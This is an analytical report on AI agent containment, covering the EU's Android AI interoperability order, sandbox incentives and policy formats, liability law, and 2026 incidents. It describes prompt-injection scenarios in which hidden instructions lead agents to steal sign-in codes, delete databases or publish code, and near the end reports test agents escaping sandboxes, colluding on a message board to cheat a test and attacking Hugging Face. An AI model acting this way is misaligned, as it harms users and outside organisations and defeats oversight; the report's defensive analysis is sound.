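Apple's best argument is against the draft's reliance on users to decide which apps deserve access. Few people can predict what an app might do with several permissions at once, such as reading the screen and controlling other apps. A consent screen that explained this properly would be too long to read, and Apple expected the Commission to reject it as an obstacle to competition. The draft also let developers ask for consent inside their own apps and describe their use of data in their own words, which would help a dishonest developer. One user's consent can also expose other people, whose messages and contact details are on the phone.

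Apple objects to a system in which consent is the only protection, not to consent itself. Siri and Apple's alternative to the draft both ask users to confirm some actions.

Apple also argues that the platform owner has an incentive to protect users, who hold it responsible for the whole device, while app developers may profit from collecting data or keeping people engaged. This is plausible for some developers, but the argument resembles the one about trust that the Commission rejected in 2025, and it leaves out the platform owner's interest in promoting its own assistant.

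Apple also objects that independent vetting would split responsibility. If a harmful app passed an outside assessment, users might not know whether to blame the assessor, the developer or the platform. Apple compares the draft's approach to removing the referee from the pitch, but Google would be judging assistants that compete with its own. Apple is right that somebody has to be responsible for a bad assessment, but rules could assign that responsibility to an outside assessor.

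In the filing, Apple also argues that Article 6(7) is a rule about parity and cannot require a gatekeeper to build something its own services do not use. It gave the example of several wake words working at once, which Google did not seem to offer. The Commission kept that requirement but gave Google an extra year to meet it.

### Apple's "trusted OS agent"

As an alternative, Apple proposed placing a trusted agent, part of the operating system, between a rival assistant and the phone. If a user asked a rival assistant for the number of an upcoming flight, the draft would have let the assistant search the phone's data itself. In Apple's design, the assistant would send a request to the OS agent, which would find the right email and return only the flight number. For actions such as sending a message, the OS agent would check the assistant's proposed action, ask the user to confirm if necessary,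 and then carry it out.

The design has security advantages. The assistant would receive less data, so an attacker who misled it would have less to steal. The system could also withhold some things completely, such as password screens. Apple says users would have equivalent ways to open and interact with rival assistants, and that rivals could compete on the quality of their AI.

However, Apple calls the intermediary "AI-native", and Apple's own filing cites research in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to hidden instructions. An intermediary built on such a model might be vulnerable too, and every assistant on the phone would depend on it. Fixed limits on what the intermediary can release would help, but Apple has published little technical detail.

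The effect on competition is just as uncertain. The OS agent would limit what a rival's assistant could do, and Apple's software would handle the rival's most sensitive requests. The arrangement would be fairer if Siri had to send its requests through the same agent.

### What the permission study found

To support its argument about consent, Apple cites *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 205 people in the US through an online survey service and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with the assistant's tools, such as a travel-booking service. They could agree or refuse, either permanently or just once. Five questions included data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect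 unnecessary data.

Apple says 90% of participants granted excessive permissions. The original study found that 90% shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. The share who did so at least once was 97%, higher than Apple's figure suggests, and no participant got every decision right.

Apple misreports another figure. It says that when agents wrongly presented data as necessary, 78.2% of users agreed to share it. In the paper, this is a share of decisions, not users, and it covers only cases in which participants themselves had thought the data was necessary. When participants recognised that data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time.

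The study also found more caution than Apple's summary suggests. People overshared mostly when the data seemed harmless or they were unsure what it was for. For example, they allowed unnecessary access to a workspace's name 88.9% of the time. With highly sensitive data, they often made the opposite mistake, withholding their Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task needed them.

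These answers came from an imaginary exercise in which nobody's real data was at risk. Wu and colleagues had also asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more careful, so people might overshare more in ordinary use. The questions were about passing pieces of information to tools. Apple is probably right that letting an assistant watch the screen or operate other apps would be harder to judge, but the study did not test whether people understand what that access means.

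The study also doesn't support Apple's remedy in particular. Wu and colleagues call permissions indispensable and propose software that learns each person's preferences and makes routine decisions for them. Their version predicted 85.1% of participants' choices correctly. Either an operating-system maker or an independent supplier could build such software.

### What the Commission changed

The final order answers several of Apple's complaints. If Google chooses to restrict the feature that lets one app operate others, a simple game can no longer use it just because the user taps "Allow". Google can assess applicants itself and suspend an assistant that endangers users. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says the measures contain "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. It also notes that the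 EU's data-protection law and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, still apply.

Wolters Kluwer argues that these changes give control back to Google. The restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. A rival cannot match Gemini on them until it satisfies Google or a certifier Google has approved. The conditions about a developer's reputation also resemble the judgements about trust that the Commission had rejected a year earlier. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices.

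That would be a reasonable distinction, and the risk does justify an assessment, but Google doesn't have to run every part of it. The Commission could have appointed the appeals body, for example, or made Gemini pass the same tests as its competitors. Publishing the tests and the required scores would also make a phrase like "adequately hardened" harder to abuse.

The Commission also made Google's compliance harder for outsiders to check. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports as they fell due. The final order requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission requests public versions of the others. The draft also required Google to provide particular programming interfaces, which a rival could test and complain about. In several places, the final order requires only an equivalent result. The Commission will have to do more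 of the checking itself, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that it has enough staff.

*Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that the order makes rival assistants part of Android and leaves Google no oversight of them. The second claim is wrong, because the certification scheme and the power to suspend give Google oversight. Its concern about resources is more convincing, since certification does not cover background execution or wake words, and several assistants running at once could drain the battery. Google can set rules for background work, but it must apply them equally to its own apps.

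In April, before the final order, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed an alternative in which all assistants would get ordinary app-level access and only those certified under the Cyber Resilience Act would get deeper access. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, was criticising the Commission's approach, but its proposal would have based certification on public law instead of terms that Google writes. A general security certificate might still miss problems particular to agents, such as prompt injection.

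### Google goes to court

Google wanted a still larger role. MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats* (2026) reports an August blog post in which Google said that it and phone manufacturers should keep handling vetting, certification and enforcement for microphones, cameras, screens and device controls. This would cover the live sensor access that the order leaves outside certification.

On 28 September 2026, Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the order. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the challenge as Case T-639/26. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google says the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also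 argues Android is already open to other services. Android is open in that people can install ChatGPT on it, but the Commission's complaint is that such an app cannot use features like screen automation.

A challenge at the General Court does not automatically suspend an order, so Google has to keep to the timetable unless the court intervenes. Such cases often take years, so rival assistants may well be using the features before the court rules. The order is legally binding, although the Commission cannot impose fines in this type of proceeding.

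Daring Fireball thinks it most likely that few companies will use the new access, because AI companies may not want to build features for one operating system in one region. It compares the order to Apple's system for running other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU, which had not led to any releases. Assistants may do better, since many already have Android apps that their makers could extend. But the makers will first have to pass certification, and the terms for that do not exist yet.

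### Siri AI stays out of the EU on iPhones

The clearest effect on users so far involves Apple, which the Android order does not cover. In June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said it would not release it in the EU with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act and says EU regulators accepted none of its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Apple had given no release date.

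Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the talks had been described as constructive but that Siri AI was still unavailable on EU iPhones.

Apple said it would offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs, where Article 6(7) does not apply, so it seems willing to let Europeans use the assistant. It objects to giving other assistants comparable access on iPhones and iPads, perhaps because of a real security concern, a wish to protect Siri from competition, or both. A gatekeeper can comply with a duty of equal access by offering the feature to nobody. Users then lose the company's own assistant, and rival assistants gain no better access.

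Google would find this harder because Gemini is already on Android phones in Europe. Daring Fireball suggests Google might still remove Gemini's special access instead of sharing it, but doubts the order allows that.

Under the same article, the Commission could act if Microsoft gave its own agent access to Windows features that Codex or Claude Code could not use. Unlike a US plaintiff, it would not first have to prove harm to competition in a defined market. Microsoft could still rely on the integrity exception. The Commission's treatment of Google suggests that it would now accept some form of certification for agents, although its 2025 decision suggested it would not.

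### A misled assistant on an Android phone

By late 2027, the developer in the running example might ask a certified rival assistant on an Android phone to read the library's web page and email a colleague a summary of the changes. This time the hidden instructions tell the assistant to find a recent sign-in code in the phone's messages and send it to the attacker.

The assistant has permission to search messages and send email because the developer agreed to both weeks earlier. Certification may have made the assistant better at resisting such attacks, but it cannot block an individual email. Android could let the developer stop the email by showing its recipient and contents before it is sent. Google would probably find this check easier to justify if it applied to Gemini too, but Google would also have to show that the check was necessary.

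Apple's trusted OS agent might prevent the theft earlier by withholding sign-in codes from all assistants. A fixed rule in Android could do the same without an AI intermediary, if the system could reliably recognise the codes.

If the attack succeeded and spread to other users, Google could suspend the assistant's access to the restricted features. This would protect people while the developer fixed the problem, but it would also disable much of a competitor's product over a mistake that Gemini might also make.

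## Incentives, portable policies and lock-in

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that security often fails when the people who could prevent a loss are not the ones who bear it. One example was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, so banks had good reason to secure their systems. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

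A similar split in losses can occur with AI agents. If an agent leaks a developer's cloud keys, the developer's employer pays for whatever a thief does with them. The company that chose the agent's default settings may lose only some goodwill, depending on the liability rules.

### When a worthwhile sandbox stays off

Suppose a sandbox costs $4 per user each year because some commands fail and some people use the agent less. Without the sandbox, each user has a 0.2% chance per year of an attack that costs $5,000, which is an expected loss of $10. If the sandbox prevents that loss, it saves a net $6 per user each year.

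The vendor may still leave containment off if the vendor bears the full cost of the friction, through lost sales, but only a share of the losses.

| Vendor's share of losses | What the sandbox saves the vendor | Vendor's net gain | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | –$3 | Off |
| 40% | $4 | $0 | Either |
| 60% | $6 | $2 | On |

These numbers are invented, but they show which changes would matter. A vendor that had to bear more than 40% of losses would turn the sandbox on. If better engineering cut friction to 50 cents, even a vendor bearing 10% of losses would gain by turning it on.

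A sandbox that is off by default does not prove that the vendor has bad incentives, though. If a classifier already prevented 80% of the losses, the sandbox would save only another $2 and still cost $4, so even a vendor that bore every loss would be right to leave it off.

### Model vendors want few interruptions

An agent that keeps stopping is less useful, so a vendor has a commercial reason to make exceptions easy. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and some other settings also favour convenience. For example, if a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about commands that use curl, a common download tool, it can also run those commands outside the sandbox without asking, according to Anthropic's documentation.

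GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, also leaves the choice to users. Unless their employer has set a policy, they have to turn on its local sandbox with a command, according to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which built the containers that this sandbox uses.

The best reply is that containment can reduce interruptions. Anthropic's sandbox removed most permission prompts in internal testing, and a vendor would gladly turn on a sandbox that made its product more pleasant to use. OpenAI faces similar commercial pressure and ships Codex with the sandbox on. But sandboxes do cause some friction. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs cannot connect even to an approved server, because they ignore the proxy that carries all permitted traffic.

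Reputation also gives vendors a reason to be careful. In the example, a vendor that bears 10% of losses would turn on the sandbox if each successful attack also cost it more than $1,500 in lost business. That is plausible when the customer is a large employer. But reputation works only if customers learn about an attack and connect it to the agent, and a thief may wait months to use stolen keys.

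Vendors can improve their reputations by being open about failures. When Anthropic published its account of how it contains agents, which covered the leak through its own servers, Willison (2026) called it "fantastic" and singled out its stories of missed risks.

Open-source release is a stronger commitment because others can use the code without trusting the vendor's description of it. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains how to run GitLab's own agents inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. The instructions specify which version to install, so Anthropic cannot change GitLab's sandbox boundary just by publishing an update. However, the release does not help Claude Code users who never turn the sandbox on.

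### Operating-system makers have other products to sell

Customers are likely to blame Microsoft if agents keep damaging Windows computers, so Microsoft has a reason to contain them well. It also sells an agent that competes with other companies' agents, as well as the services that employers use to manage agents. In June 2026 Microsoft said that Agent 365 would use Entra and Intune to apply MXC's limits to particular agents. The MXC container is free, but Microsoft sells subscriptions to all three services. It therefore has a reason to make MXC work with its own services first and with competitors' management software later.

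The incentive is probably stronger on phones. Scott Morton points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that most people use a single phone, so an AI company without good access to it cannot reach them another way. The maker of the phone's operating system gains from a competitor's poor access even if its own assistant is no better. Scott Morton compares Android's treatment of Gemini with Google's payments for default placement in search, which cost it tens of billions of dollars a year. The comparison rests mainly on Google's past conduct, and Scott Morton acknowledged that it was not yet clear whether or how Google would shut out rival AI services.

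Microsoft has a good reply on the desktop. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* stresses that MXC is a development kit and a policy model, not a product for sale. MXC is open source, so anyone can copy and change the code. It runs on macOS and Linux, and competitors have adopted it. It sends usage data to Microsoft only if the program enables this, the Windows user consents and the employer's policy allows it.

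GitHub (2026) announced that employers could set rules for Copilot's local sandbox through Intune or other device-management products. GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) lists Jamf, a competitor of Intune, and general tools such as Chef and Ansible among the ways to deliver Copilot's settings. This is good evidence against lock-in for one agent's settings. But it does not let Jamf create and retire Entra identities for agents, which Microsoft's plan for session containers assigns to Microsoft's own services.

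On 6 October, the day before MXC's first stable release, version 1.0, Microsoft also removed its warning against treating MXC as a security boundary. By then it had fixed some of the preview's faults, such as the inability to block particular paths on Windows, but MXC's Mac containers still could not filter by hostname.

### Independent suppliers gain from alarm

A company that sells only containment benefits when customers think their existing protection is inadequate. After its July tests, Red Hat published an article on why an agent "needs two sandboxes", one of which was Red Hat's own product.

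In the test of stolen secrets, Red Hat's engineers ran the harmful command themselves instead of tricking a model into running it. This was a fair way to test the sandbox, which has to work even when the model is deceived. But the result doesn't show how often a real agent would run such a command, which customers need to know to decide what protection is worth. If a supplier persuades customers that the yearly chance of a $5,000 loss is 2% instead of 0.2%, their estimate of the expected yearly loss rises from $10 to $100, and a $50 product seems worth buying.

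Independent suppliers also need access to other companies' platforms. OpenShell on Windows depends on MXC, for example, so Nvidia might hesitate to criticise Microsoft's enforcement. There is no sign that Nvidia has held back. McAfee and Symantec complained loudly about Vista even though they depended on Windows.

In the suppliers' favour, a company that sells only containment tools could lose its whole business if a boundary fails. Red Hat also described its method, used a kernel bug that attackers were already exploiting, and acknowledged that no combination of tools removes every risk. On Linux, competition may discourage exaggeration, because new suppliers can enter the market without anyone's permission. InfoQ (2026) describes one such project, Guardian Shell, which applies separate kernel rules to each agent without changing the agent's code.

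### One policy in three formats

Competition puts pressure on a supplier only if its customers can switch to another. Rewriting a small policy for different tools gives some idea of how hard switching is.

The developer in the running example needs three rules for the dependency update. Commands may change only one project folder, may not read credentials, and may contact only the npm registry, a public server that supplies JavaScript libraries.

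In the format of Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the policy looks like this:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/"],
    "allowRead": ["."],
    "allowWrite": [".", "/tmp"],
    "denyWrite": []
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
    "deniedDomains": []
  }
}
```

`~/` stands for the developer's personal folder and `.` for the project. Commands can normally read almost the whole computer, so the policy blocks the personal folder, which contains the cloud keys, but allows the project inside it. Some development tools are also in the personal folder, so the developer would have to add exceptions for them.

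The MXC version uses the field names that Microsoft published with the June preview:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["/usr", "/lib", "/etc"],
    "readwritePaths": ["/home/dev/project", "/tmp"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
}
```

This policy lists everything that commands may use, and the keys are not on the list. Its last line blocks all network access, so the update cannot download anything yet.

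Allowing access to the registry is harder because it depends on the operating system. On a Mac, MXC rejects rules that name a host, and Microsoft's October documentation recommends keeping the list of hosts in a separate proxy, which leaves the developer with two policies to maintain. Willison pointed out in an online discussion that Anthropic's runtime accepts a list of hosts on the Mac, using the same Apple sandbox. The runtime includes its own proxy, so the limitation is in MXC, not macOS.

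OpenShell's format, which NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents, is the most detailed:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/etc, /lib, /usr, /proc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/dev/null, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  package_registry:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/npm
      - path: /usr/bin/node
    endpoints:
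      - host: registry.npmjs.org
        port: 443
        allow_encoded_slash: true
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
```

The network rule lists the programs that may contact the registry and lets them read from it but not upload to it. With the `hard_requirement` line, OpenShell will not start if it cannot apply the file rules. By default, OpenShell would print a warning and, on a kernel without Landlock, run the agent with no Landlock protection. OpenShell contains the whole agent, so a working policy would also need an entry for the model's server.

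### What carries over

A short script could translate the list of writable folders. But copying only what one policy allows can produce a weaker policy in another format. If the developer copied only the entries for the project folder and the registry from OpenShell to the Sandbox Runtime, commands could read the cloud keys again, because the runtime allows reading by default.

Even within one product, the same path can mean different things in different settings files. In Claude Code, `.` means the project folder in the project settings but Claude Code's own settings folder in a developer's personal settings. A developer who copied the rules from one file to the other would block the project by mistake.

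The network rules also differ. The npm registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, since anyone with an account can publish a library there. Under the Sandbox Runtime policy, an agent following the hidden instructions could publish the project's source code using the attacker's account, because the proxy checks only that the hostname is approved. OpenShell would block the upload because its rule permits only reading.

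OpenShell's rule has its own weakness. The npm program runs on Node, a program that runs JavaScript, so the policy has to list both. Any other JavaScript program that uses the same copy of Node can then contact the registry, including an installation script in a malicious library.

The remaining differences are mostly in settings outside these short files.

| | Sandbox Runtime in Claude Code | MXC | OpenShell |
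|---|---|---|---|
| Network rules can name | Hosts | Different things on different systems | Hosts, ports, programs and types of request |
| Exceptions | Claude Code's permission rules and modes | Left to the agent that uses MXC | Network rules can change during a session, but file rules cannot |
| Identity | The user's own account | The user's account or a separate one | A restricted account, which the policy can specify |
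| A credential the job needs | A placeholder that a proxy replaces | A separate proxy | A placeholder that works only for a particular destination |
| Record of a blocked connection | Claude sees the blocked host's name | Diagnostic logs, including Windows events | A log entry under the rule's name |

Exceptions are easy to overlook when switching tools. Claude Code saves a developer's "don't ask again" choices as permission rules, and its sandbox adds the approved websites to its allowed list. Copying only the sandbox section would lose those approvals. Copying every rule would keep them, but might also carry over old approvals that nobody remembers granting.

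Credentials take more work. Suppose the update needs a password for a private registry. In Claude Code, a developer can "mask" the password, so commands receive a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to chosen hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt web traffic. On Linux, Claude Code can also mask a password stored in a file, but on a Mac it blocks the file, so a tool that needs the password stops working.

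OpenShell also uses placeholders, but it ties each one to a host, port and path and refuses requests that do not match. MXC has no such feature, according to Varlock's *MXC (Windows)*. Varlock offers its own credential proxy for this purpose, so a customer who wants placeholders with MXC may need another supplier.

The same word can also mean different things in different tools. In OpenShell, "audit" applies to one network destination. Forbidden requests to that destination are recorded but allowed through, and the rest of the sandbox stays on. MXC's audit mode turns off the sandbox for the entire run to record what a trusted program uses. An administrator who expected MXC to behave like OpenShell could run hostile code with no containment.

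### Shared formats

In an online discussion of Microsoft's release of MXC 1.0, a developer who builds on OpenShell asked why every company was shipping its own sandbox instead of agreeing on a common policy model. Another participant replied that MXC has to support several operating systems, a requirement OpenShell does not meet. In June, InfoQ had found no dominant security model for agents.

MXC makes policies partly portable, since a single format covers Windows, macOS and Linux. But a common format cannot make an operating system enforce a rule it does not support, so a rule that works on Linux may fail on a Mac. MXC rejects hostname rules on Macs instead of silently ignoring them, so the developer discovers the problem before relying on the rule.

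Microsoft has also proposed the Agent Control Specification as a shared format. Customers can judge any such format by whether two companies' tools block the same actions when given the same file. Besides field names, the companies would need to agree on test cases, such as opening a key file through a link or uploading to an approved registry, and on a rule that a tool must refuse to start if it cannot enforce part of the policy. Competitors would also need some say in later versions, or the format's owner could change it to suit its own products.

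The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is already a common standard, but it has a different purpose. It defines how an agent lists a server's tools and calls them by name. Because these messages have a standard form, OpenShell can allow calls to a tool named `create_issue` and refuse calls to `send_email`, whichever agent makes them.

OpenShell cannot yet check the details of an allowed call. For example, it can let an agent create issues but cannot restrict the agent to private projects. It also does not inspect what an MCP server sends back, so hidden instructions in a reply can still reach the model.

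MCP also has no rules for which files or websites a tool may use. In Claude Code, a local MCP server runs with the developer's full access, outside the command sandbox. A server can label a tool as read-only, but under the protocol's specification, agents should not rely on labels from servers they do not trust. An agent that runs a shell command does not use MCP, so the protocol could not have expressed the first rule in the developer's policy.

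### What it costs to switch

All three policy formats are public, which makes leaving easier, but a customer also depends on the software that enforces the rules and the service that distributes them.

| | Policy format | Enforcement | Central management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Runtime | Published | Open-source code on top of the operating system | Claude Code's managed settings, for Claude Code only |
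| MXC | Published | Open-source code, plus closed parts of Windows | Mainly Entra, Intune and Agent 365 |
| OpenShell | Published | Open-source code, with MXC underneath on Windows | OpenShell's open-source gateway |

MXC's enforcement may become less open as it improves. On older versions of Windows, the June code that Holmwood studied set up most of a container's restrictions itself, and anyone could read that code. On newer versions, closed Windows code sets up those restrictions, so outsiders can inspect less of the enforcement. Microsoft has published instructions for calling this Windows code directly, so a competitor could use the same enforcement with a different policy format.

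A company that changes supplier has to do several kinds of work:

- translate the rules, and find substitutes for those with no equivalent;
- test each project again, since a missing folder or website can break a build;
- review old exceptions and decide which to keep;
- move credentials and agent identities, and update the services that recognise them;
- rewrite security alerts that depend on the old log format, and keep the old logs readable;
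- teach staff what the new prompts and errors mean.

An open format mainly reduces the first cost. Open-source enforcement helps mainly if the supplier is sold or abandons the tool. Microsoft has promised not to break compatibility during MXC's 1.x versions. This should spare developers from rewriting their policies after each update, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to leave.

Management is probably the hardest part to replace. If a company's email, storage and accounting systems have rules that recognise agents by their Entra identities, the company could translate its MXC policies in an afternoon and still need months to change those rules.

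Suppose switching costs $60 per user and a competitor's boundary would be worth $6 more per user each year. The customer would need ten years to recover the cost, so the current supplier can offer a much worse product and still keep the customer. The customer can lower that cost in advance by keeping its own plain list of what each agent may do and a set of forbidden actions to test any new tool with. It can also send logs to a system that its containment supplier does not control.

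## Who answers when containment fails

A customer can leave a supplier whose boundary has failed, but that does not compensate them for the damage. Contracts usually put most of the loss on the customer. EU law gives private individuals stronger claims than it gives businesses, and is phasing in security duties for software makers until the end of 2027.

### One deleted database, three suppliers

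Suppose the developer in the running example works for a German company. One firm makes the coding agent, another makes the laptop's operating system and a third supplies the containment tool. This time the hidden instructions tell the agent to delete a database of customer orders. The boundary should keep the agent away from the database, but it fails. Recovering the data and compensating customers costs the company $2 million.

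The company will look first at its contracts. Business terms for AI services and security software typically promise little about results and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They often also exclude lost data and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Windows licences limit claims to the price of the software. Open-source licences, like those for OpenShell and MXC, usually disclaim liability, so a customer without a paid support contract may have no one to claim against.

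Say the company paid the agent's maker $60,000 in the past year, the tool's supplier $30,000 and the operating-system maker $10,000. Even if all three had broken their contracts and paid up to their caps, the company would recover $100,000, or 5% of its loss. It would also have to prove each breach, and each supplier could blame another or the company's own settings. The agent's maker would bear at most 3% of the loss, below the 40% share at which the vendor in the earlier calculation would enable its sandbox.

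Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for security failures. Small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

### Liability caps after the CrowdStrike outage

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty data file crashed its computers in July 2024. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October. CrowdStrike's lawyer had already written that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

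A liability cap may not hold if the supplier behaved badly enough. In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the file on one computer, and that it had changed Delta's systems without permission. That early ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

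German law similarly prevents a company from excluding liability in advance for its own deliberate acts, and courts rarely accept standard terms that exclude gross negligence. The company with the deleted database would therefore want to know what each supplier knew beforehand. A vendor that had ignored repeated reports of the same security hole would be in a much weaker position than one that missed a new kind of attack. A vendor's public statements would matter too. Anthropic's current warning about its sandbox's limits would help it in such a dispute, whereas its bolder claim of 2025 would have helped the customer.

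People without a contract can have an even harder time. Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot limit its liability by contract.

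The German company cannot claim under the Directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the same agent had deleted a student's family photographs, the student could claim the cost of recovering them.

The student would also be better protected against suppliers who blame each other. If defects in both the agent and the containment tool caused the loss, the student could claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two would then split the cost. A manufacturer does not owe less because an attacker wrote the hidden instructions. It also remains responsible for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply security updates the product needs.

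The Directive has other gaps. It covers data that a product destroys or corrupts but not data that is only leaked, so it would not help someone whose agent sent private files to a stranger. EU data-protection law may provide compensation if the files contained personal data. The Directive also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so a business still depends mainly on its contracts and national law.

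### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning about them. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess risks, supply security updates throughout a support period and ship products in a secure default configuration. Anthropic might have to explain how a product whose sandbox is off by default meets that last requirement.

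The Act sets stricter rules for products that other systems depend on for security. It lists operating systems as "important" products, whose makers can assess their own compliance if they follow approved EU standards. Hypervisors and container runtimes, the programs that run containers, are in a higher class that generally requires an outside assessment. Cowork's boundary depends on a hypervisor. Claude Code's command sandbox would probably not fall in the higher class, because the Act classifies a product by its core function, and Claude Code's core function is programming.

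A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the customer. A breach can still help a private individual in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

The AI Act also provides no compensation. Its most relevant rules require the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. A 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems matters little here, because an ordinary coding agent is seldom in that category. The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose model rules since 2 August 2026, and its first big test involves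 agents that escaped before any customer was using them.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's test models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's summary in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared message board to try to cheat on a test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the company did not recognise what was happening.

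OpenAI said it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it, according to California's complaint (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

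OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, took full responsibility and suspended all security tests that might reach the public internet.

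Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The case dated from January, but nobody noticed it until August. All four cases involved tests built by the same partner.

These incidents show that companies with expert staff and full control of a test can fail to notice that its boundary is open. They do not measure how often Codex or Claude Code escapes on a customer's laptop. Anthropic says its models ran without the security safeguards that come with released versions, and the tests involved attacking computer systems.

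### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly, so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, which is one reason a company might prefer to monitor less.

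The new controls failed about a month later. On 20 September, a research model taking a test gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and stopped running its most capable models. An automatic stop had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's own monitors detected the problem this time, whereas in July a victim had to report it.

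The second pause ended on 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the rules that OpenAI published in November. Models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its models try to break out of the test environments. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts staff and pauses the work. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt, and the output also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. Models must pass a safety review before OpenAI's employees use them, and another before public release.

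OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were unbreakable. It decides which incidents to make public. Employees can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal advisory group settles disagreements.

### The Commission's inquiries and the US lawsuits

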